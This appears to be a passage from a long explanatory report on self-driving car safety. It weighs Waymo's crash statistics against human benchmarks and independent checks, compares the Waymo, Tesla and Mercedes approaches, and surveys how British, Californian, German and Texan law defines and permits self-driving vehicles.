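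Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, because nobody has mileage data by time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving during those hours than ordinary cars do, the comparison is a little unfair to Waymo.

### Checks from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues read the federal reports on automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. This let them account for unreported crashes without estimating how many people fail to report. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and had 736 crashes after removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

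Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own figure, with an interval of 68 to 89 per cent.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were clear cases, but the researchers counted all the doubtful ones against Waymo, so the result is more likely to understate Waymo's safety than to overstate it. Even if all seven crashes of unknown severity had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72 per cent below the human rate.

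The results vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. The rate of crashes with cyclists was also slightly higher, but there were only three, and the interval runs from about 60 per cent lower to nearly four times as high.

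Nearly half of the crashed Waymos in the study had nobody inside, which lowers Waymo's injury rate even if its cars drive no better. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports the same 82 per cent reduction for airbags as for injuries.

As another check, the reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims, in which somebody seeks payment from the party they hold responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving newer cars, which often have automatic braking and other aids.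 Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from its modern fleet.

Swiss Re's check uses different records from the crash studies, but Waymo took part in it. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses. NAMIC says insurers can't rate automated miles differently from human ones without this data.

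### Who caused the crashes

Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, which is sensible because a company shouldn't judge its own crashes. But knowing who was at fault helps explain what kinds of mistakes remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit it from another direction, half of them while it was stopped. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four.

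These descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, so they may favour the company. Rear-end injury crashes are 48 per cent rarer for Waymo than for human drivers. In Waymo's latest data, they still account for nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, because other types have fallen further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total only if its rate falls by more than the total does. The larger share therefore does not by itself show that the cars invite rear-end collisions by braking for no good reason.

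The more likely mistakes in the 78 crashes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 miles per hour, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still was wrong in this case, though it would have been right for the Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023.

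The exception was in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time. The car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, which Waymo says is better than a human could have done. Understanding AI asks whether the car should have been going more slowly to begin with. An attentive driver who sees children and parked cars outside a school may slow down before anyone steps out, which a comparison of braking times doesn't measure.

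### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and fled.

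The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down. Axios reports that police found nobody at fault.

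Waymo's figures cover the times and places of the San Francisco and Tempe deaths, so those crashes are probably two of its three serious ones. The count may be slightly low. The figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, but The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report of another there in June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver was seriously injured.

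A likely reason is that Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and it doesn't always have the report by the time it publishes. Even if the true count were six instead of three, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

### Why Tesla's figures are hard to compare

Tesla has released much less about its robotaxis. Understanding AI found that the company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and March 2026. But Tesla redacts nearly everything important from its federal reports, including the description of what happened. Its cars also carried human monitors for much of that time.

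In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents". By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 per 380,000 miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 29 per cent chance of driving that distance without an injury crash. Tesla's result is therefore compatible both with excellent driving and with driving worse than a human's.

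Tesla's supervised system has driven far more miles, but its crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. Together they would crash once every million miles, while the software alone would crash a hundred times as often.

The driving also differs, because owners use the supervised system on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and can switch it off when the road gets difficult. If a driver takes over in a construction zone and then hits something, whether the company counts the crash against the system depends on how long before the impact it checks whether the system was on. A fair comparison with Waymo would need Tesla's driverless mileage by city and month, and full descriptions of its crashes.

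### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths per mile driven are so rare that it is hard to show that even a large fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the scale of the problem in 2016. If deaths occur at random at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 per cent when rn reaches about 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

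Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate in 2024, the same calculation gives 250 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles fall between the two, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and two people had died by the end of June. With two deaths, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n. Over Waymo's mileage, that is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. By this test, Waymo's record can't yet show that its cars are safer than the average American driver.

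The national rate is a poor comparison for Waymo, though, because it includes motorways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues provide a better one. In the cities they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need only about 136 million miles to show that it was better.

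Over the 271 million miles Waymo's vehicles have driven, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes, and Waymo's vehicles were in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Waymo also says that it hasn't driven far enough to assess deaths separately.

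Anyone who leaves out both deaths because the Waymos didn't cause them, and then applies the rule of three, also has to leave out the human-driven vehicles whose drivers were equally blameless. The 4,895 human-driven vehicles include many of these, and removing them lowers human drivers' expected total.

Serious injuries are a better guide than deaths for now, because human drivers would have had 58 serious-injury crashes. The reduction in deaths may turn out to be smaller than 95 per cent, since even a careful self-driving car can do little to avoid being hit from behind by a speeding driver.

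### Changing software and new cities

Bryan Reimer of MIT objects that Waymo's software changes constantly, so its older miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. The totals are partial evidence against this. Waymo drove more than a third of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82 per cent, the same as at the end of 2025. If the new miles had been no safer than human driving, it would have dropped to about 52 per cent.

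Reimer's objection is stronger when applied to a single update. At four million miles a week, Waymo covers 24 million miles in six weeks and would expect about 16 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would probably notice within the six weeks. But it would expect only 0.3 serious crashes, too few for anyone to detect a doubling. The update that made cars drive past stopped school buses would not have shown up in either count, because Waymo reported no collisions from it.

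The figures also apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so its September results don't cover the roads where its cars kept entering closed lanes. None of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

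When Waymo enters a new city, it has almost no local record. It lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, and that is strong evidence that its cars have fewer of them.

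A company's record elsewhere is useful evidence when it enters a new area. Waymo's injury rate is well below the human benchmark in all five areas, so a sixth with similar streets and weather will probably go well too. That record would be weaker evidence for a city with icy roads. It is reasonable to rely on the record less as conditions become less familiar, and to expand slowly enough that a bad result would show up while the fleet was still small.

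### Dangers that don't count as crashes

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for motorways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. Then an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI reports that two people in the truck complained of back pain.

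Waymo reported this crash to NHTSA, but its comparison with human drivers excludes both motorway crashes and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and this crash was both. The second exclusion has a fair justification, because police records don't list a human driver who causes a crash without being in it. But it also leaves some of the harm that a badly stopped car can cause out of the comparison.

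Near misses don't appear in the crash figures either. A car that enters a closed lane and meets no workers isn't counted, nor is one that passes a school bus while no child is crossing. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the delay isn't counted, even if the patient dies. The Verge Today points out that such obstructions rarely appear in the federal data. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and block ambulances, but nobody counts those events well enough to say whether humans or driverless cars do it more often.

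Near misses are useful to an operator or a regulator because they come sooner than injuries. Eleven entries into closed lanes in forty days can reveal a fault long before it kills a road worker. The federal system isn't built to monitor near misses. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the system isn't good enough to track even crashes during a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for supervised and driverless driving.

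### Whether a better average is enough

Waymo's strongest reply is that people are getting hurt now. By its own estimate, its cars have already avoided 841 injury crashes. Teoh told Claims Journal that the cars do better than people because they don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. Those failings injure people every day, so removing them can easily outweigh a few strange errors that no human would make.

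When the IIHS study came out, the Governors Highway Safety Association welcomed the results in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association, as saying that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". According to Waymo, a later RAND study modelled the choice between deploying cars that are slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying early could prevent more harm.

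Whether robotaxis reduce injuries depends on what they replace. At Waymo's rates, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving they replace. The service therefore reduces injuries if it replaces at least 18 human-driven miles for every 100 it drives. A taxi service can easily do that, though it might not if many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or walked, and if its cars travel a long way empty. Waymo says total traffic would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit, but that is the wrong calculation because it doesn't separate miles that replace human driving from miles that add to it.

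The human average is also a low standard in one respect, because it includes drunk and reckless drivers. A driver who is always sober and attentive may be much safer than average, and Waymo's results don't show how its cars compare with such a driver. But the average is the right comparison for a decision about a whole city's streets, because all of the city's drivers use them.

A good average safety record is a strong reason to let the service run, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault in place. Regulators can usually respond to a failure without taking all the cars off the road. In November 2026, for example, California kept Waymo off its motorways but let it drive on city streets, where nearly all the evidence of its safety comes from.

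Rare failures can also end a service that is safer on average. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Cruise's in 2023 and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut both programmes down. If Waymo's cars do prevent hundreds of injuries a year, a mistake that ended the service would lead to far more harm, through injuries no longer prevented, than the crash itself caused.

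## How the definition shapes what is built and sold

A company can't remove every failure before it sells anything, so it has to decide which ones it can accept in its first product. The choice depends largely on what it counts as success. Waymo and the main Chinese robotaxi companies began by removing the driver in a small area and then enlarged the area. Tesla began with a car that tries to drive anywhere while its owner watches, and it is now trying to remove the need for the owner to watch. Mercedes-Benz sold private cars that took over the driving completely, but only in slow motorway traffic.

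| | Waymo | Tesla's supervised system | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | An empty driver's seat on chosen streets | A car that attempts almost any road | A driver who can read in a traffic jam |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Maps | Detailed, made before the service opens | Ordinary navigation maps | Detailed, for approved motorways |
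| Help when stuck | Remote staff and road crews | The owner | The person in the driver's seat |
| Who answers for the driving | The company | Usually the owner | Mercedes, while the system is on |
| Customer pays | By the ride | By the month | About $2,500 a year |
| Growth comes from | New areas and more cars | Car sales and software updates | Higher speeds and more roads |

### Remove the driver, then widen the area

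Waymo's choice goes back to a 2013 experiment, when it was still a project inside Google. Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways but needed supervision. Krafcik told Reuters in 2017 that cameras had filmed employees napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The company gave up on systems that rely on a driver to take over.

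When a car has nobody to take over, even its first version has to cope with nearly everything in its area, so the company has good reason to pay for any sensor or map that helps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shapes and distances, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds through rain, fog and dust. A detailed map shows what the street normally looks like, so the car can use more of its computing power on whatever has changed.

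Waymo also runs a separate safety system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes after the company published this description. The system can block a path into a closed lane only if the car has recognised the closure.

The cost of expensive equipment is easier to recover on a taxi than on a private car. If the extra sensors cost $30,000, they add 10 cents a mile over 300,000 miles of taxi work, but 25 cents a mile over the 120,000 miles that an owner might drive in ten years. The owner also has to pay the full amount at the start. The price of such equipment has fallen, though. In 2024 Baidu, which runs the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go, put the cost of its RT6, a purpose-built robotaxi with lidar, at under $30,000.

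Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have followed much the same plan as Waymo in Chinese cities, running driverless cars in approved districts that grow over time. Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* lists WeRide among the companies that have also committed to supervised systems, and suggests that profits from these systems could pay for faster growth in driverless cars.

### Drive everywhere, then remove the supervisor

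Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in October 2016, when it also said that every car it was building had the hardware needed to drive itself. Four years later it gave a small group of customers a version that could try to drive on city streets. By the end of 2022 that version was available to any North American owner who had paid for the option, and in 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name.

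A system meant for every road has to fit in every car Tesla sells, including those whose owners never pay for it, so the sensors must be cheap. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its main models in 2021 and relies on cameras, arguing that people drive by sight. A detailed map of every road would also be a burden, and Musk used to dismiss systems that depend on such maps as brittle. Tesla doesn't need remote staff because the owner is in the car and is the driver if something goes wrong.

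Customers pay for the system before it is finished, which is its main commercial advantage. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* gives 0.85 million active subscriptions in early 2025 and 1.28 million a year later. Tesla reported 1.48 million for the second quarter of 2026. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that the total reached 1.74 million by the third quarter, when more than 75 per cent of new cars delivered in North America came with a subscription. That share was 55 per cent in the second quarter, according to StatementDog's transcript of Tesla's investor call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

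Musk's pay depends partly on Full Self-Driving subscriptions, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*. His 2025 award includes goals of 10 million subscriptions, with those for supervised cars counting toward the total, and a million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla therefore has a strong reason to make the supervised product pleasant enough that people keep paying, whether or not this brings it closer to driving without human supervision.

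### What a tenfold improvement is worth

Suppose that once every 1,000 miles, a car makes an error that would probably cause a crash unless somebody stepped in. An owner who lets it drive 12,000 miles a year has to step in about 12 times. If engineers then cut the error rate to one in 10,000 miles, the owner steps in about once a year and may well tell friends that the car drives itself.

In a driverless fleet that covers four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February, a tenfold improvement would cut serious errors from 4,000 a week to 400, with nobody in the cars to correct them. The fleet would need another 400-fold improvement to get down to one a week. An improvement that makes the supervised product feel finished would therefore still leave the driverless service far from ready to open.

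The errors the system makes in owners' cars are useful to the developer, though. If all 1.74 million subscribers let their cars drive 12,000 miles a year, Tesla's system would cover about 21 billion miles, roughly a hundred times Waymo's distance. At one error in 10,000 miles, it would make about two million errors a year, and drivers would mark many of them by taking over. Waymo can't gather failures on that scale, and it would be irresponsible to try.

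A driving system that needs supervision works only if drivers catch its errors, and people get worse at watching for something as it becomes rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A swerving car is easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered image, but a supervising driver may wait months for an error.

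In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable driving system on a test track for about half an hour, until the car failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag in its lane. Twenty-one of them hit the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits. They saw it but seem to have expected the car to deal with it. This is a problem for carmakers that monitor drivers with a camera, because the camera can show where drivers are looking but not what they expect the car to do.

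Habit also affects drivers' attention. In a small field trial by IIHS and MIT, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with a system that steered for them as at the start.

As long as a car relies on its driver to catch errors, the driver's loss of attention can cancel much of the gain from better software. If the software makes an error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 100, the car crashes once in 100,000 miles. If errors become ten times rarer but the driver now misses four in 100, it crashes once in 250,000 miles instead of once in a million. If the driver misses ten in 100, the car is no safer than before. These miss rates are invented, and nobody has measured how they change over years with a system that hardly ever fails.

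### A car that takes over in a traffic jam

Mercedes tried to avoid this problem by letting the driver stop watching the road. Its Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, reached the American market in late 2023 on the S-Class and EQS saloons. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, describes it as the only such system a private buyer there could get. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for any crash the system caused while switched on.

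A maker that accepts this responsibility has a strong reason to keep the operating domain small. According to Particle News, Drive Pilot worked only on mapped motorways in Germany, California and Nevada, in daylight and clear weather, with readable lane markings and often a car in front to follow. In the United States it worked only up to 40 miles per hour. Roadworks were a weakness for Drive Pilot too. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz USA told dealers to install an update that made the system available more often, including in certain construction zones.

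American buyers paid about $2,500 a year. Someone who drove in suitable traffic for ten minutes on each of 230 working days would get 38 hours of use, at about $65 an hour. Rain or dark winter evenings would reduce those hours and raise the hourly price.

In January 2026 Mercedes paused the system. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to mounting costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers, none of which concerns how safely the car drove. Particle News adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar in 2024.

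BMW also concluded that demand was too low for Level 3 to make money, as its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March. The company is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and Stellantis had already shelved its own in 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports that buyers in Germany paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that often switched itself off, and that Drive Pilot remained constrained even after its speed limit there rose to 95 kilometres per hour.

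Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with a supervised system that works in cities, has no lidar and costs $3,950 for three years, about half Drive Pilot's price per year. Customers can use the new system on far more of their trips. But it is one SAE level lower, so the driver has to pay attention the whole time, with the difficulties that Victor and colleagues found.

A small domain is a much bigger drawback for a private car than for a taxi. Waymo can decline a trip that its cars can't do and send the car to another customer, while the owner of an S-Class has to get to work whatever the weather. Mercedes is still working on both kinds of vehicle. WardsAuto reports that the company is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour, which would cover ordinary motorway travel, and testing a Level 4 robotaxi based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

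### Tesla without a driver

Tesla's driverless service had passed one million unsupervised miles by September 2026 and had nearly two million by the end of that month. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) cites a Tesla safety report for a total of 10 million by December. If the last two totals are right, the cars averaged more than 800,000 miles a week in the autumn, about a fifth of Waymo's rate in February. Tesla also reports no injuries between 22 January and 18 October.

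All this driving takes place inside fixed areas. In October the service ran in six metropolitan areas. Lambert found that most zones were small and that the cars kept to slower roads and largely avoided motorways. In the San Francisco Bay Area the cars still carried a safety driver. By December Tesla counted eight cities in Texas and Florida, with Las Vegas and Arizona next.

The Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service on 3 September. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told investors in October that the company wanted to deliver some to customers by the end of the year. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) asks what a buyer would do with one. A Cybercab works only inside Tesla's zones, and its owner can't drive it out of them. Ehsan puts the price at about $30,000 plus about $300 a month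 for the software, and Musk expects Tesla to keep "the vast majority" of the cars.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that the private cars due to join Tesla's robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027 are to run the same software as the robotaxis. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, notes that Tesla has yet to explain what owners will earn or how insurance will work. The insurance question is more important, because an owner who is at work while the car carries strangers can hardly answer for its driving.

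Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk forecast at the 3 December meeting that driverless Teslas would work everywhere in 2027. He also said there that Tesla's staff now move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do it isn't finished. A system that worked everywhere would still sometimes get stuck, and far from Tesla's zones nobody from the company would be near enough to collect the car.

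### The "false summit"

In its August post, Waymo calls the attempt to reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance "a false summit". The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets it, surely correctly, as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because a human supervisor may unconsciously handle situations that would have been new to the system.

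A careful Tesla owner who sees construction cones ahead may take the wheel 200 feet early. Tesla then has a recording of a person driving through the cones, but no evidence of whether the car would have stayed out of the closed lane. Tesla can rerun the scene in simulation, though simulations have weaknesses. A supervised car also never has to perform the fallback. It doesn't have to choose a place to stop, wait for help or deal with a police officer at the window. These were the things that went wrong for Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo in the San Francisco power cut.

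Waymo has an interest in this argument. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt would favour Waymo itself, because it has the longest driverless record. Waymo has also relied on human supervision. It tested for years with safety drivers and still uses them where it isn't ready to operate without them.

Tesla is relying on the size of its fleet. On a 2025 investor call, Musk said there were millions of cars on the road that "with a software update, become full self-driving cars", and that Tesla was making a couple of million more each year (StatementDog, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). If that happened, Tesla could have more self-driving cars than Waymo overnight, without building any more.

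Part of this has already turned out to be wrong, since older Teslas can't run the unsupervised system. Some of their owners bought the option years ago. In October, shareholders asked when those owners would hear about a free upgrade. The question was the fifth most popular on the list, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones.

The case for generality is stronger. Tesla's software drives under supervision in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 people have used it for about 100 million miles. Waymo has nothing comparable outside the areas it has prepared. In November Tesla began releasing version 15, which it says handles key safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Tesla counted. Taken at face value, it would reduce the error rate in the earlier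 example from one in 10,000 miles to one in 250,000, and a fleet of Waymo's size would still make 16 errors a week.

Tesla started from driver assistance and now has cars with nobody at the wheel. Their ten million driverless miles are hard to reconcile with Waymo's strongest claim, that only a purpose-built system can become driverless. Waymo's weaker claim, that supervised miles can't replace driverless ones, looks right. Tesla had billions of supervised miles when it began service in Austin, but it still put an employee in the front seat, kept the area small and avoided fast roads.

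### What it costs to widen a domain

Expanding to a new city requires things that have little to do with how well the car drives. The company needs a depot, chargers, permits, people to clean and collect the cars, and time to test. Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026. It has started preparing in Toronto too, but CleanTechnica reports that Waymo hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

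Suppose these local costs come to $10 million a year and each ride brings in $4 more than it costs to provide. The service breaks even at 2.5 million rides a year, or about 6,800 a day. A town with 1,000 rides a day would lose more than $8 million a year, even if the cars drove there perfectly. Adding a suburb next to an existing depot is much cheaper, so a robotaxi company will tend to expand around the cities it already serves long before it reaches small towns.

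J3016 allows a company to limit a domain for business reasons, so an outsider looking at a service map can't tell whether a district is missing because the cars can't handle it or because too few people there would pay. Waymo's absence from most of rural America is therefore poor evidence of whether its cars could drive there.

Widening the service within a city pays well. Waymo's paid trips in California rose from about 122,000 a week at the end of 2024 to 315,000 in June 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. The newsletter forecast two million a month by early 2027, nearly 50 per cent above the June rate. That forecast depended on motorway trips, and in November California closed motorways to Waymo's driverless cars.

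Tesla's supervised system avoids nearly all of these costs. The owner buys the car, washes it and drives it out of trouble, so expanding to another town costs Tesla almost nothing. Tesla loses much of that advantage when its cars drive without a supervisor. When a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk said, "The taxi life is a hard life." Ehsan reports that Tesla is reworking service centres in four cities to look after its own Cybercabs.

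### Are the two routes meeting?

Tesla's and Waymo's driverless services have become much more alike. Tesla has zones, remote staff and depots. It is even building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*. Waymo has taken a step towards the general competence that Tesla has always wanted. It now prefers a few large learned models to many small specialised ones, and uses a vision-language model to interpret scenes far outside its training data.

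Waymo and Tesla still disagree about sensors. Waymo treats lidar and radar as indispensable, while Tesla's robotaxis operate without them on slow roads in mostly sunny states. Driving in fog or heavy rain at motorway speed would be a fairer test, but Tesla's driverless cars have done little of either.

Waymo and Tesla also differ about what the zones are for. Waymo expects to keep adding areas for many years. Musk sees them as a brief stage before the software works everywhere, and he has set a deadline of the end of 2027. How quickly Tesla opens new areas should show which view fits its cars better. If each city still needs months of local testing, Tesla will have a business like Waymo's with cheaper sensors. If Tesla can open a hundred cities at once and the cars drive well in them, its supervised miles will have given the software abilities that Waymo has to develop one city at a time.

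## What the law allows to be called self-driving

Tesla must comply with the law on driverless vehicles before it opens a new driverless zone, and with separate laws on what a seller may call a car when it advertises its supervised system. In California, the supervised system needs no driverless permit because a person is driving, but the state can still penalise Tesla for giving it a misleading name. Waymo needs permits regardless of what it calls its cars.

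### Britain's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let the British government authorise a vehicle for automated use if it satisfies a "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A robotaxi with an employee in the front seat, ready to stop it, would fail the test. A remote assistant who only gives guidance when the car requests it would probably not disqualify the car.

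The government will apply the test to particular locations and circumstances, so the same vehicle can pass in one place and fail in another. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers, explains that each authorisation must specify where and when the feature passes, and how a person switches it on and off. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the example of a car that passes only on a motorway in daylight, which means British law would not treat it as self-driving in a village or after dark.

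An authorisation must also specify whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge". According to the official explanation quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a feature needs one if it can drive for only part of a journey, like a motorway chauffeur system, but not if it can drive the whole way, like an airport shuttle bus. Airport shuttles make the role test look too easy, but the authorisation would show how limited the shuttle's route is.

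The Act's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British law already holds people to much the same standard, since it is an offence to drive worse than a competent and careful driver would. That standard is stricter than the human average that Waymo uses as its benchmark, so Waymo's crash record is good evidence for a British authorisation but not enough by itself.

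According to CMS, a vehicle must have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction to pass the legal part of the test. This requirement would count against a car that often drives into closed lanes, even if it never hits anyone and the fault therefore doesn't appear in crash statistics.

The authorisation scheme is not yet in force. The government's 2025 timetable was to have it running in the second half of 2027.

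### Permits for chosen places and conditions

California law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person's physical control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies this definition to Levels 3 to 5 and issues different permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and public use. A company applying for a public-use permit has to describe the operating domain and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. The company needs further approval to widen that domain and a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

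Because a permit covers a stated domain, the DMV could bar Waymo's driverless cars from motorways in November 2026 and still allow them on city streets. A car can still leave its permitted domain by mistake, as in 2025, when a routing error put a Waymo on a motorway where it wasn't supposed to drive.

In 2023 Mercedes obtained a California permit for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for traffic jams. A Mercedes with this system was legally an autonomous vehicle. A Tesla with the supervised system attempts almost any road, but it isn't legally autonomous because a person has to watch it.

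Germany's 2021 law covers vehicles with an "autonomous driving function" that can drive without a driver in a defined operating area. The federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority approves the area. The operator must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. German law therefore calls a vehicle autonomous while requiring a human to be available to help it, which Reimer of MIT would consider a contradiction.

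Texas relies more on companies' own declarations. Since late May 2026, companies have needed the state's authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. They declare that the vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and they give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but it doesn't approve each district in advance. This may help explain why Tesla removed its safety drivers in Texas first.

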